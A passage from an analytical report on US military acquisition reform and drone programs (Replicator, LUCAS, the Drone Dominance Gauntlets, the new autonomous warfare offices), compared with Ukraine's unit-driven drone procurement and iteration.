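The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, entered the middle tier with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an aircraft that had been flying for decades, so it was likely to be quicker than a hypersonic missile. GAO recommends that fast programs start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed, though GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The change would make the five-year limit more realistic, but it could also just move the slow work to before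 the five years begin. Auditors would have to include the time spent maturing the technology to judge the change fairly.

Other transaction agreements speed up contracting because they are exempt from most standard procurement rules. The Pentagon uses them mainly for prototypes. A small company can sign one without setting up the accounting department that a traditional contract may require. If the government held a competition for the prototype, it can often award the follow-on production contract without holding another.

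The company still needs someone to pay for production. Suppose a new jamming-resistant radio passes its trials in March 2027. The 2028 budget request has normally gone to Congress by then, so the Army would have to include the radio in its request for fiscal year 2029, which starts in October 2028. The radio would wait 19 months for production money even if everyone supported it and Congress passed appropriations on time. Officials can sometimes move money from another program, but that requires approvals and an office willing to give up the money. During the wait, the company has to keep its engineers employed, and the enemy has time to change its jamming.

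Prototypes can also stall because nobody planned for what happens after the demonstration. GAO found that 14 of the 23 middle-tier programs didn't intend to develop a minimum viable product, and that some were ending without fielding anything usable. Of the four programs that entered the middle tier specifically to field a system quickly, only one has fully moved into production.

The software pathway avoids some of these problems by having programs release software repeatedly. These programs use short requirements documents, agree with users on how they will be involved, and should deliver improvements at least once a year. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for all software in weapon systems. It can't shorten the work on hardware such as engines, and a drone's new targeting software may still need new cameras to run well.

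### Reforms since 2025

Hegseth announced a much broader overhaul in November 2025. It replaced the offices that managed groups of programs with portfolio acquisition executives, each responsible for a whole area of capability. In theory, an executive could move money from a failing missile to a better one without defending each program separately. Hegseth also ordered the end of JCIDS. The accompanying strategy calls for weapons built from replaceable parts with shared technical standards, more feedback from troops, and test plans that fit the size and type of the program.

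The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy, moved in the same direction. It requires the defense secretary to ensure that the acquisition system delivers capabilities quickly and puts users' needs first. It also supports management by portfolio and encourages the military to buy commercial products. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon's technology chief to align its scattered innovation offices. In July the Army gave its portfolio executives authority over materiel release, the decision that equipment is ready to go to units, according to Edwards (2026), in *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*.

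Steckler thinks these changes carry their own risks. A portfolio executive's office now has to handle contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to do, after the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. JCIDS was slow, but companies could learn from it what the military wanted, and without it they may have to guess. Putting one office in charge doesn't guarantee speed either. A single office has run the F-35 since 2001, and the program still finished its original development over a decade late.

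The newest assessment, a separate GAO report published on December 3, 2026, under the same main title, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, compared the services' reform plans with the methods of leading companies. The plans gave people affected by a decision a chance to comment, but fell short on iterative development and on letting portfolio managers make trade-offs. The second shortfall is the most important, because a portfolio executive who can't move money has much the same job as the official the position replaced. GAO attributed the shortfalls partly to reluctance within the services to give those managers full authority, and partly to the difficulty of joining up requirements, budgets and acquisition after decades of running them separately.

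These findings are about plans, and nobody has yet measured the overhaul's effect on delivery times. The twelve-year average can't show that effect, because GAO's July assessment relied mostly on data from 2025 or earlier. Even if a program that started under the new rules in early 2026 took only five years, it would not deliver until 2031. Shorter times from need to contract, or more programs starting with mature technology, would be better early evidence.

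History gives some reason to doubt that acquisition reform will achieve much. Steckler points to a 2011 Army history of acquisition reform since 1960, subtitled "An Elusive Goal", which found that repeated studies had recommended similar changes and produced only minor improvements. *Durable Defense* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, blames incentives inside the Pentagon that favor continuity over experimentation.

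Congress has also had trouble passing the next authorization act. The House passed its 2027 version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version to protest the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also voted to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending the act to the Senate. Businesses were still lobbying both armed services committees in October (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The act's acquisition provisions, whatever their final form, will take years to affect deliveries.

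### Eight barriers to military AI

Better acquisition rules would remove only some of the obstacles to using AI in war. Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the main example, and asks which would remain in a total war against an enemy as strong as the United States.

| Barrier | Steckler's example | Expected effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
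| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, though some units left the drones behind | Gives way after early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator, a program to buy drones quickly, had to use the services' existing contracts | Mostly falls away |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
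| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Output rises, but shortages and high labor costs remain |
| Testing and evaluation | Autonomous weapons must prove that they can work near friendly troops and civilians | Speeds up, down to a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A Navy captain delayed an AI update during fighting in 2024, unsure about using it in combat | Remains difficult |
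| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but human approval remains |

Steckler therefore expects a major war to end most political and bureaucratic resistance, and cultural resistance somewhat later. Steckler bases this judgment on interviews, military experience and history, but the historical evidence is mixed. Ukrainian commanders at first dismissed FPV drones as crude, then changed their minds as Russia gained an advantage with them. But American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, despite urgent requests, and hundreds died as a result. Steckler could answer that those wars never threatened the country's survival. If so, the prediction is little guide to a limited war, such as one over an island far from the United States.

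The Second World War is the most encouraging precedent for fast acquisition, but the United States had two years to prepare before it joined the fighting. Even with that time, it put the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more of the planes to engine trouble than to enemy action.

The reforms since 2025 mainly aim to reduce bureaucracy, which Steckler expects a major war to do anyway. They should still help in a crisis too small to have that effect, and they could get useful weapons to units before a war begins. Hegseth's overhaul also promises to rebuild the industrial base. Peacetime work may matter more there, because an emergency order can waive a milestone review in an afternoon but a new battery supply chain takes years to build.

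## American programs built to go faster

Since 2023 the Pentagon has tried to get drones to units quickly by going around the standard process. The Replicator program aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems in two years. LUCAS is an American copy of Iran's Shahed drone. Drone Dominance is a series of competitions for cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, each followed by a large order. All three moved much faster than a major weapon program, but each has bought far fewer drones than Russia or Ukraine.

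### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. The Pentagon wanted to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, officials presented the program as an answer to China's military buildup. They also hoped to develop a repeatable process for the services to buy drones.

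For Replicator, the services and regional commands proposed systems that already existed or were close to it, and a committee led by Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose among them. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran the effort. The Pentagon found about $500 million for fiscal 2024, partly by moving money out of other accounts, and requested a similar sum for 2025. One early choice was the Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone that the Army already planned to buy.

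This approach avoided much of the usual wait between identifying a need and signing a contract, but Replicator depended on the services because it had to use their existing contracts. The services would also have to pay for crews, repairs and further orders after the two years ended, and a service that had never asked for a particular drone boat would have little reason to spend money on it.

The program fell well short of its target of "multiple thousands". T.S. Allen, who had run its first phase at the DIU, said in 2025 that the team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had "thousands more on contract". Even 999 drones would be less than half of two thousand, the minimum needed to meet the target.

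Part of the trouble was the choice of systems. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some were unreliable and that others cost too much or took too long to build in quantity. A few were little more than concepts when officials picked them.

The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could direct drones from different makers together. If each company supplies its own control station, a unit with drones from six companies may need six stations and separate training for each. Shared software would let one operator direct a mixed group, where otherwise the military would need nearly one pilot per drone. But the software has to translate orders for every model, and a change to any one drone can break the connection.

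Replicator missed its public target. Its defenders judge it as an experiment in buying, and a DIU manager has described it as a "prototype effort". They have a point, since Replicator picked systems, signed contracts and delivered some drones in about the time the services need to prepare a single budget. But Hicks had promised fielded weapons, and calling the program a prototype effort afterward lowers the standard.

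Secrecy makes either verdict hard to check. The Congressional Research Service reported that some members of Congress had trouble getting information about Replicator. In 2025 the Pentagon declined to tell DefenseScoop the program's current status or cost, so outsiders can't tell how many of the thousands of systems on contract reached military units.

That year the Pentagon moved the work to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. The DIU went on to run Drone Dominance, which publishes its orders and deliveries online.

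### LUCAS

LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, began as a much smaller project. Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory and ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office at the time, described its origins to Altman for *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon* (2026). The United States obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in early 2024, and the idea of building an American version reached him that May.

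Horowitz recalled that nobody in the Pentagon thought the project was a terrible idea, but nobody had planned to pay for it. It needed only tens of millions of dollars, yet supporters had to make the case separately to the Pentagon's research office, the DIU and the services before they finally persuaded Hicks that the risk was worth taking at that price.

The drone had still not been fielded when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. Horowitz gives much of the credit for its survival to Alex Lovett, a Pentagon prototyping official who kept the project moving after its original supporters had left the government. In fiscal 2025 the manufacturer, the Arizona company SpektreWorks, received $30 million from a fund for products that have finished development but have no program of record. The fund is meant to support these products while they wait for production money, because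 that wait stops many other prototypes.

Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, had LUCAS drones on an airfield in its region by November 23, 2025, and announced its first squadron of them ten days later. A Navy ship launched one in the Arabian Gulf on December 16. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on February 28, 2026, in the war with Iran.

People variously describe this as taking seven, eighteen or about twenty-one months, depending on the dates they choose.

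| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | Operational use | 7 months |
| Idea reaches Horowitz, May 2024 | Drones at a base in the Middle East, November 2025 | 18 months |
| Idea reaches Horowitz, May 2024 | First combat, February 2026 | About 21 months |
| Russia begins firing Shaheds at Ukraine, September 2022 | First combat, February 2026 | About 41 months |

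The seven-month figure comes from the Indiana National Guard, which hosted some of the experiments. It leaves out the whole search for funding and most of the engineering. Twenty-one months is the fairest figure for the project itself. But the need for a cheap long-range attack drone was fairly obvious by the end of 2022. Counting from Russia's first Shahed attacks roughly doubles the time, mostly by including a period when the United States had no project.

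Even 41 months is quick by American standards, and LUCAS had several advantages that most weapons don't. Iran had already worked out the design and Russia had tested it in thousands of attacks, so the engineers knew the basic concept worked. SpektreWorks could use modified commercial manufacturing. Central Command was eager to experiment and had an immediate use for the weapon. The Wall Street Journal reported that LUCAS was only a mock-up when officials chose it over more mature systems, so the choice still carried some risk. But copying a proven aircraft is far easier than inventing a hypersonic missile, so LUCAS is weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon could field something nobody has built before.

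LUCAS also departed from the American habit of buying small numbers of the best weapons. Horowitz estimates that the money for 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles would buy 46,000 LUCAS drones, or 115 for each missile. But each drone carries a much smaller warhead than a Tomahawk and is, in Horowitz's words, "pretty easy to shoot down". Horowitz would use the drones in large numbers to overwhelm air defenses, or send them alongside better missiles to confuse the enemy and clear a path.

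Either tactic requires many drones. Horowitz thinks the United States could use tens or even hundreds of thousands of these cheap precision weapons. The government owns the LUCAS design, so he suggests having many companies build it at once, as American shipyards did with Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War, and giving the best producers larger orders. So far the numbers are small. The Pentagon sent Central Command just over 1,300 one-way attack drones of all types in the first ten months of 2026, while Russia has launched almost a thousand at Ukraine in a single night.

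### How Drone Dominance works

The Drone Dominance program buys the small FPV drones that both armies in Ukraine use in the millions. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the military to equip every squad with small one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026. The program followed, with a budget of $1.1 billion and four competitions, called Gauntlets, about six months apart.

In each round, companies bring their drones to a military base, where troops fly them through a set of missions and score them. The program publishes a ranking and buys from the companies at the top. In the first round, orders ranged from 1,500 to 3,000 drones depending on rank, and a company that delivered early could win an extra order. Later rounds should have larger orders, lower prices and fewer winners. The tests also get harder. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told the Senate that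 later rounds would include more defenses against drones, so that companies have to cope with lost communications and navigation. (Owen West was then the Pentagon's senior adviser on the program and Travis Metz its manager.)

Unlike the winner of a standard contract, a company that wins a Gauntlet has to compete again six months later, and a loser can come back with a better drone. DefenseScoop listed XTEND Reality and Swarm Defense Technologies among the companies not selected in the first round, and both won places in the second.

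Officials have scaled back their targets since announcing the program. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* described a plan to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion, an average of just under $3,000 each, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300. By February 2026, West and Metz were promising the Senate more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. In June, the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gave a final target price of about $3,000. Buying 200,000 drones with $1.1 billion would allow an average of $5,500 each, more than the original starting price, although some of the money presumably pays for testing and other costs.

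### Gauntlet 1

The first round moved quickly up to the contract stage. The program asked industry for information in November 2025, picked 25 companies from hundreds of written submissions, and began flying their drones at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. Troops flew roughly 800 sorties in two weeks. In Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, Metz said this pace felt "insanely slow" to commercial entrepreneurs but "recklessly fast" by Pentagon standards. The results came out in early March, about four months after the first request.

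The British company Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner, SkyFall, came first with a version of the Ukrainian Shrike drone that its pilot can control through a fiber-optic cable. They had redesigned the drone to remove Chinese parts, which the rules restrict. In *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (Axios, 2026), a Skycutter representative said SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month, about four times the number the Pentagon planned to buy in the whole first round. The representative also called many of the rival entries "quite overengineered".

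Production then fell behind schedule. The program wanted half of the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By August 25, more than five months after the competition, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order (60 percent), according to figures from the program's website reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). That is the most recent count available. Only three of the eleven companies had finished: Neros, Griffon Aerospace and UDD, the American arm of a Ukrainian manufacturer. Most of the others had delivered about half. Roblin attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of parts made outside China.

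Even the 13,440 figure overstates what units could use, because the military had not accepted every drone delivered. In June, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026), Neros had shipped all 2,400 drones in its order, but the military had accepted only 1,040. In August, five weeks before the deadline for equipping every squad, all the drones Skycutter, UDD and ModalAI had delivered were still waiting for inspection. Roblin thinks faulty components or just slow paperwork could explain the delay.

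Officials often put the first round at 30,000 drones, but fewer were ordered. In February West and Metz gave 30,000 as the size of the planned order, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* said the top scorers were competing for a share of "up to 30,000". In June the War Department described the 30,000 as already bought. The program's website that month showed only 20,000 on order, from ten companies, because the third-place company, Napatree, had no contract and the other orders were smaller than planned. By August Perennial Autonomy had replaced Napatree and the total had risen by 2,320, about the size of one company's order.

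Most likely, 30,000 drones were planned and 22,320 were ordered. Neros also won a bonus order for 2,000 drones by finishing early. If the website's total of 22,320 excluded that order, orders came to 24,320, still well short of 30,000. By August, deliveries had reached only 45 percent of the original plan.

### Gauntlet 2

The drones in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program improved a lot between rounds of testing. In the latest round, troops flew 1,858 sorties at Fort Carson, Colorado, with 23 models from 19 companies. All 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first round had reached 10 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

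Some of this improvement came from selection. The second round had a qualifying event in June, with 49 companies and 79 drones, which presumably removed many of the weaker designs. It also had separate contests for long-range strikes and close-quarters fighting, so short-range drones no longer lowered the average distance. Still, a jump this large in about six months is hard to explain by selection alone, which suggests that repeated competition pushes companies to improve. Reaching 15 kilometers on a test range doesn't show that a drone can hit a target while an enemy jams it, however.

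The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second-round winners. Perennial Autonomy came first in the long-range contest, although three weeks earlier the program's website had shown no deliveries from its first-round order. The company had delivered other drones directly to units. Neros, one of three companies that had delivered their first orders in full, won the close-quarters contest and came third at long range. The other two, Griffon and UDD, didn't win a place in either contest.

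That result works against the program's other goal of building up American industry. A company that hires workers and buys machines to fill one order may have nothing for them to do six months later. Choosing the best drone each time favors quality, but industrial depth depends on factories staying open. The plan to cut the number of winners to between three and five by the last round will make the problem worse. The bonus orders for early delivery partly offset this. The program could go further by counting past deliveries in the score, although that would make it harder for a newcomer with a better design to win.

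Six months between rounds is also slow by the standards of the war in Ukraine. In the earlier model of the Swan and the Finch, a drone that loses half its effect about every two months keeps an average of 43 percent if updated every six months and 85 percent if updated monthly. American drones don't yet face an enemy who adapts to them every week, so the slower pace does less harm for now. West and Metz also said that winning companies would work with frontline testing units and change their drones in weekly or monthly cycles. If that happens, the Gauntlets will only determine who gets the orders, and most of the improvement will happen between rounds.

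The third round should come about six months after the second, and the fourth and last about six months after that. Officials also added a separate competition for "bomber" drones, which they planned to start in October 2026.

### One office for drones

Until mid-2026, the services, the DIU and several task forces each ran their own drone programs. On July 1, the Pentagon created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the deputy secretary. The manager oversees the drone programs of every service along with the DIU, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which buys defenses against drones. The announcement, reprinted in Seapower Magazine as *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), also put the manager in charge of the money for these programs. The manager does not oversee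 one Navy program for medium-sized drone ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*.

*Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Hegseth took the new office's powers from the services. The office could therefore avoid the weak authority that GAO found in the services' own portfolio plans. But the services still recruit and train most of the people who will fly and repair the drones, so an office that controls purchases can send a brigade 500 drones without being able to make the brigade train with them.

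On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the military (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In the American system, the services raise and equip forces, and combatant commands such as Central Command use them in operations. The new command would do some of both. Special Operations Command already has similar powers, buying some of its own equipment and training its own specialists. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt".

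*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that, as part of the plan, Hegseth also ordered the services to create career paths for specialists in autonomous systems, and that each service will set up its own headquarters under the new command. Horowitz's theory would predict that these personnel and organizational changes matter more than the purchases.

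A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. West took leave as director of the DIU to lead it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed drones for special operations. The team is also supposed to test what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which troops work directly with companies and more of the decisions and money move to frontline units. This part of the plan comes closest to what Clark and colleagues at the Hudson Institute recommended.

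Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule that West and Strasiser issued on November 30 and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The schedule gave them until December 4 to send instructions to the force and direct the services on robotics careers. They are to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and propose a commander to the president by January 7, 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027.

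The schedule depends partly on Congress, because a new combatant command requires a change in the law. West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That might be enough to open a headquarters, but a later secretary could take those powers back. The command could also reach initial operational capability on schedule, with a commander, a staff and a few units, and still have no noticeable effect on how fast the Army changes its drones.

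The name comes from the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army. Vincent points out that France later won the Hundred Years' War.

Task Force Easy, a smaller unit, works directly on the iteration cycle. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, described American forces as "slower, less effective" than their enemies at adapting new technology. The task force concentrates on FPV attack drones and small ground robots, and runs a team that trains troops, writes tactics and helps the Army's combat training centers evaluate new equipment. Penn said that buying drones matters less than building the institutions and industry that can keep improving them (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*). The task force started under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which has since become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare. The work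 that began as Replicator is therefore in its third organization in little more than three years, and each move takes staff time away from drones.

### What went to the Middle East

On November 4, 2026, the Pentagon announced that the portfolio manager's office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command that year, at a cost of about $782 million (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). Most of the systems were for stopping enemy drones.

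| Type of system | Number delivered | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-drone systems | More than 24,000 | 94% |
| One-way attack drones | More than 1,300 | 5% |
| Surface and underwater vessels | More than 100 | Under 1% |

The counter-drone systems may well have been the right choice, since Iran's drones were an immediate threat to American bases and ships, but they don't show that the United States can now build attack drones in bulk. The Pentagon gave no further breakdown of the 24,000, so they could include anything from small jammers to complete air-defense batteries, and dividing $782 million by 25,000 would not give a meaningful price per system.

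The total is also not evidence that the reorganization sped up deliveries. The Pentagon credited the new office with a full year's deliveries, but the office had existed only since July, four months after LUCAS first flew in combat.

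## Ukraine: units that buy and change their own weapons

Until about 2024, Ukrainian combat units mostly had to take the drones that headquarters gave them. By October 2026, more than 500 units could choose drones from an online catalogue and have the state pay, according to the LB.ua interview *Раніше це був закритий клуб* ("It used to be a closed club", 2026). A Ukrainian unit that reports a problem can often order the fix itself, and its results in combat influence what the army buys next, whereas in the American programs officials mostly choose drones centrally and then send them to units.

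### From a problem to an order

The process starts when something stops working, perhaps because the enemy has changed its jamming, and the drone crew tells the manufacturer. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that staying ahead depends on "very close communication between the developers and front-line soldiers". Ruzic describes developers who work near the units and send them new software under fire. If the unit already owns the drones and the fix is only software, nobody has to write a requirement or find a new budget line.

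Larger changes need money and contacts, and Brave1 supplies some of both. It is a state-backed organization that connects manufacturers with the armed forces, investors, universities and ministries. Its chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, described its work in RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*. Before Brave1 existed, different parts of the military worked with different manufacturers, and no manufacturer could talk to every unit. Brave1 now gives grants of UAH 500,000 to UAH 8 million, depending on how mature a technology is. (The hryvnia, abbreviated UAH, is worth a little over two US cents.)

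Hrytseniuk concedes that these grants are tiny next to what the state spends on finished products. They go to ideas too immature to attract other money, and Brave1 stops funding a type of product once the market can support it. In mid-2025, for instance, it concentrated on remote control, which lets a pilot sit in a bunker far from the antenna that enemy drones attack. A year later, remote control was standard for interceptor drones.

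A new product then needs codification, which enters it in the Ministry of Defence's catalogue so that the state can buy it. The company must also pass verification, which Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency explains in *How a drone manufacturer can supply their product*. It must have no ties to Russia, Iran or Belarus, and enough money and production capacity to deliver.

These checks are much lighter than an American milestone review, but they still stop some products. Militarnyi's *First Thousand Ukrainian Mavics Went to the Front Line* describes an event where eight Ukrainian companies showed replacements for the Mavic, a Chinese camera drone. By the end of that year, four had passed testing and entered the catalogue. Approval can also be slow. The mobile repair workshop waited nine months for certification.

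Units order approved products through DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that the Defence Procurement Agency opened in July 2025 as a trial with 12 brigades. Each unit has a state budget and chooses what to order. The agency signs the contract, pays the manufacturer and oversees delivery.

The ministry reports an average of nine days from order to delivery in *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026), but its *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) specifies that this average covers only items in stock. If the manufacturer still has to build the order, delivery takes about a month and a half, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). A newly modified drone is unlikely to be in stock, so six weeks is probably a better estimate of how long a fix takes to arrive in quantity. Neither figure includes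 the time needed to engineer and approve the change.

Taras Chmut, who sits on the procurement agency's supervisory board, argues that buying drones for stock doesn't work. In a statement from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, he said a unit needs a drone that suits its part of the front at that moment, and a stockpile will contain something else. But somebody still has to hold stock for a drone to arrive in nine days. The marketplace moves the risk of holding that stock from the army to the manufacturers, who may be left with drones nobody wants after the jamming changes.

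### Points for confirmed results

Units can also buy equipment with points they earn for combat results they can prove. Under a program called ePoints, or Army of Drones Bonus, they spend the points on Brave1 Market, an online shop for military technology. In August 2025 the government connected the shop to DOT-Chain Defence and to DELTA, the military's digital battlefield system. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's announcement of the connection, *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025), described the points as a reward for destroying or damaging enemy targets. Units now also earn them for reconnaissance, delivering supplies and evacuating casualties, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders*.

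Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, which implies about $115 a point. Janes, the defense publisher, reported that units earned 914,101 points in May. At that value, those points would be worth $105 million, which fits well with Hrytseniuk's figure of about UAH 5 billion a month in purchases since the spring.

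The shop handled about half a million items in its first year. The ministry describes them as received in its anniversary statement but as ordered in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Deliveries can lag far behind orders. By late August 2025, units had placed orders worth over UAH 1 billion under the new scheme but had received only UAH 266 million worth. Orders have since grown to more than 590,000 drones in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Військові цьогоріч замовили понад 590 тисяч дронів на Brave1 Market* (2026).

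Since March 2026, combat results have influenced the state's central purchases too. The ministry ranks drones using data from the points program, both marketplaces, DELTA and another system called Mission Control. The General Staff combines this ranking with requests from units to decide how many of each type to buy, and the procurement agency signs the contracts. The Pentagon also ranks drones before buying them, through its Gauntlet competitions, but those scores come from a test range, where pilots are not under attack.

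### Who chooses and who pays

Although units can now choose, most of Ukraine's drones still come through central purchasing.

| Route | Who chooses | Source of money | Reported volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drone contracts of the procurement agency | Mostly the General Staff | State budget | UAH 333.6 billion, January–June 2026 |
| DOT-Chain Defence | The unit | State budget assigned to the unit | Over 1.5 million items worth over UAH 100 billion, July 2025–November 2026 |
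| Brave1 Market | The unit | Points | Over 590,000 drones ordered, January–September 2026 |
| Volunteer funds | Donors and units | Donations | No comparable total |

Adding these rows together would count some drones twice, because the agency's total includes DOT-Chain purchases and DOT-Chain also handles orders that units pay for with points.

H.ua reports that one in five drones the agency bought reached the military through the marketplace. In late 2025, Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Official* reported that Arsen Zhumadilov, the agency's director, expected 70 percent of FPV drones to go through DOT-Chain by the following year. The first figure covers all drones and the second only FPVs, but FPVs are the largest category in the agency's contracts, so the FPV share probably fell short of his forecast.

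Volunteers let units choose their own weapons well before the state did. Early in the full-scale war, drone units were badly underfunded, and public fundraising filled much of the gap, according to OSW, a Polish research center. Ruzic writes that groups such as United24 and Come Back Alive could raise money for a specific battlefield need within days. A donor can buy ten untested drones for one brigade without asking whether the whole army should have them. Donations therefore suit experiments very well, but they probably also favor units that are good at publicity.

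### From jamming to fiber to automatic guidance

The contest over control of FPV drones shows how long different kinds of change take. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research center, draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and engineers. In 2023 FPV drones mainly used two radio bands, so jammers could concentrate on those. By 2025 the drones used a much wider range of frequencies, and defenders needed many more jammers to cover it and still had gaps along the front. Manufacturers also switched from analogue to digital video, which is harder to intercept.

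Fiber-optic drones avoid radio jamming altogether. Ukraine's forces received 374,000 of them in 2025, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones*. The ministry reported in *Through DOT-Chain Defence, the military has received over 100,000 FPV drones* that fiber-optic models made up nearly a third of the first 100,000 FPVs that units obtained through DOT-Chain. By April 2026, the forces had received about 344,000 more fiber-optic drones, over 92 percent of the 2025 total.

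The main difficulty then became the price of fiber-optic cable. It fluctuated by a factor of two to six while manufacturers were under fixed-price contracts, according to *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones*. StateWatch, a Ukrainian procurement monitor, put the increase since January 2025 at five to seven times or more, and attributed it to demand from both armies and the construction of AI data centers. To keep deliveries going, the government let the procurement agency adjust prices in contracts already signed.

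Automatic guidance is another way to deal with jamming. The pilot chooses a target, and the drone can fly the last stretch of the attack by itself if it loses the signal. Drones with this ability came into use while production of fiber-optic drones was still growing. One of them, the Bumblebee, was funded by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Ruzic dates its first combat use to early 2025. Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring.

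By November 2026, units could order such features from the catalogue. Militarnyi's *Greater Range and Automatic Target Tracking* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Vyriy had begun selling an upgraded version of its Sokil drone, which units could buy with budget money or points. Ukrinform's *Міноборони та Brave1 масштабують технологію групового керування дронами, стійку до РЕБ* reports that the ministry and Brave1 were working the same month to spread a jam-resistant way of controlling drones in groups.

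Each of these shifts took a year or more to spread, far longer than Bendett's estimate of two weeks to three months. But that estimate counts every new drone or defense on either side, and many of those are small changes. Kirichenko gave CEPA a similar estimate, typically a few months but sometimes a few weeks, as when Russian crews try new frequencies to escape jamming. Neither estimate covers the time needed to equip an army with a new kind of drone. Changing a frequency is part of the iteration cycle, while the move to fiber was closer to a new acquisition, with new suppliers and contracts. An army can make many quick changes during one of these larger shifts.

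We can also infer little about Ukraine alone from the estimate. If something new appears every month and the two sides contribute equally, each side produces something new every two months. Ukraine can't count on keeping a lead either. Kirichenko (2025) argued in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* that Russia had learned enough to get ahead.

### Production and idle capacity

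Ukraine produced an estimated four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, it would take Ukraine about two days to produce the 22,320 drones on order in the Pentagon's first Gauntlet. Molloy's figure is higher, at 4.5 million FPV drones a year from more than 500 companies, up from about 5,000 drones from seven companies in 2022.

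FPVs are only one type of drone, so they can't outnumber all systems together. Molloy also writes that Ukrainian forces used a little over 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million over the year. The 4.5 million figure may therefore be closer to what the companies could build than to what they delivered, and four million systems of all kinds is the safer estimate.

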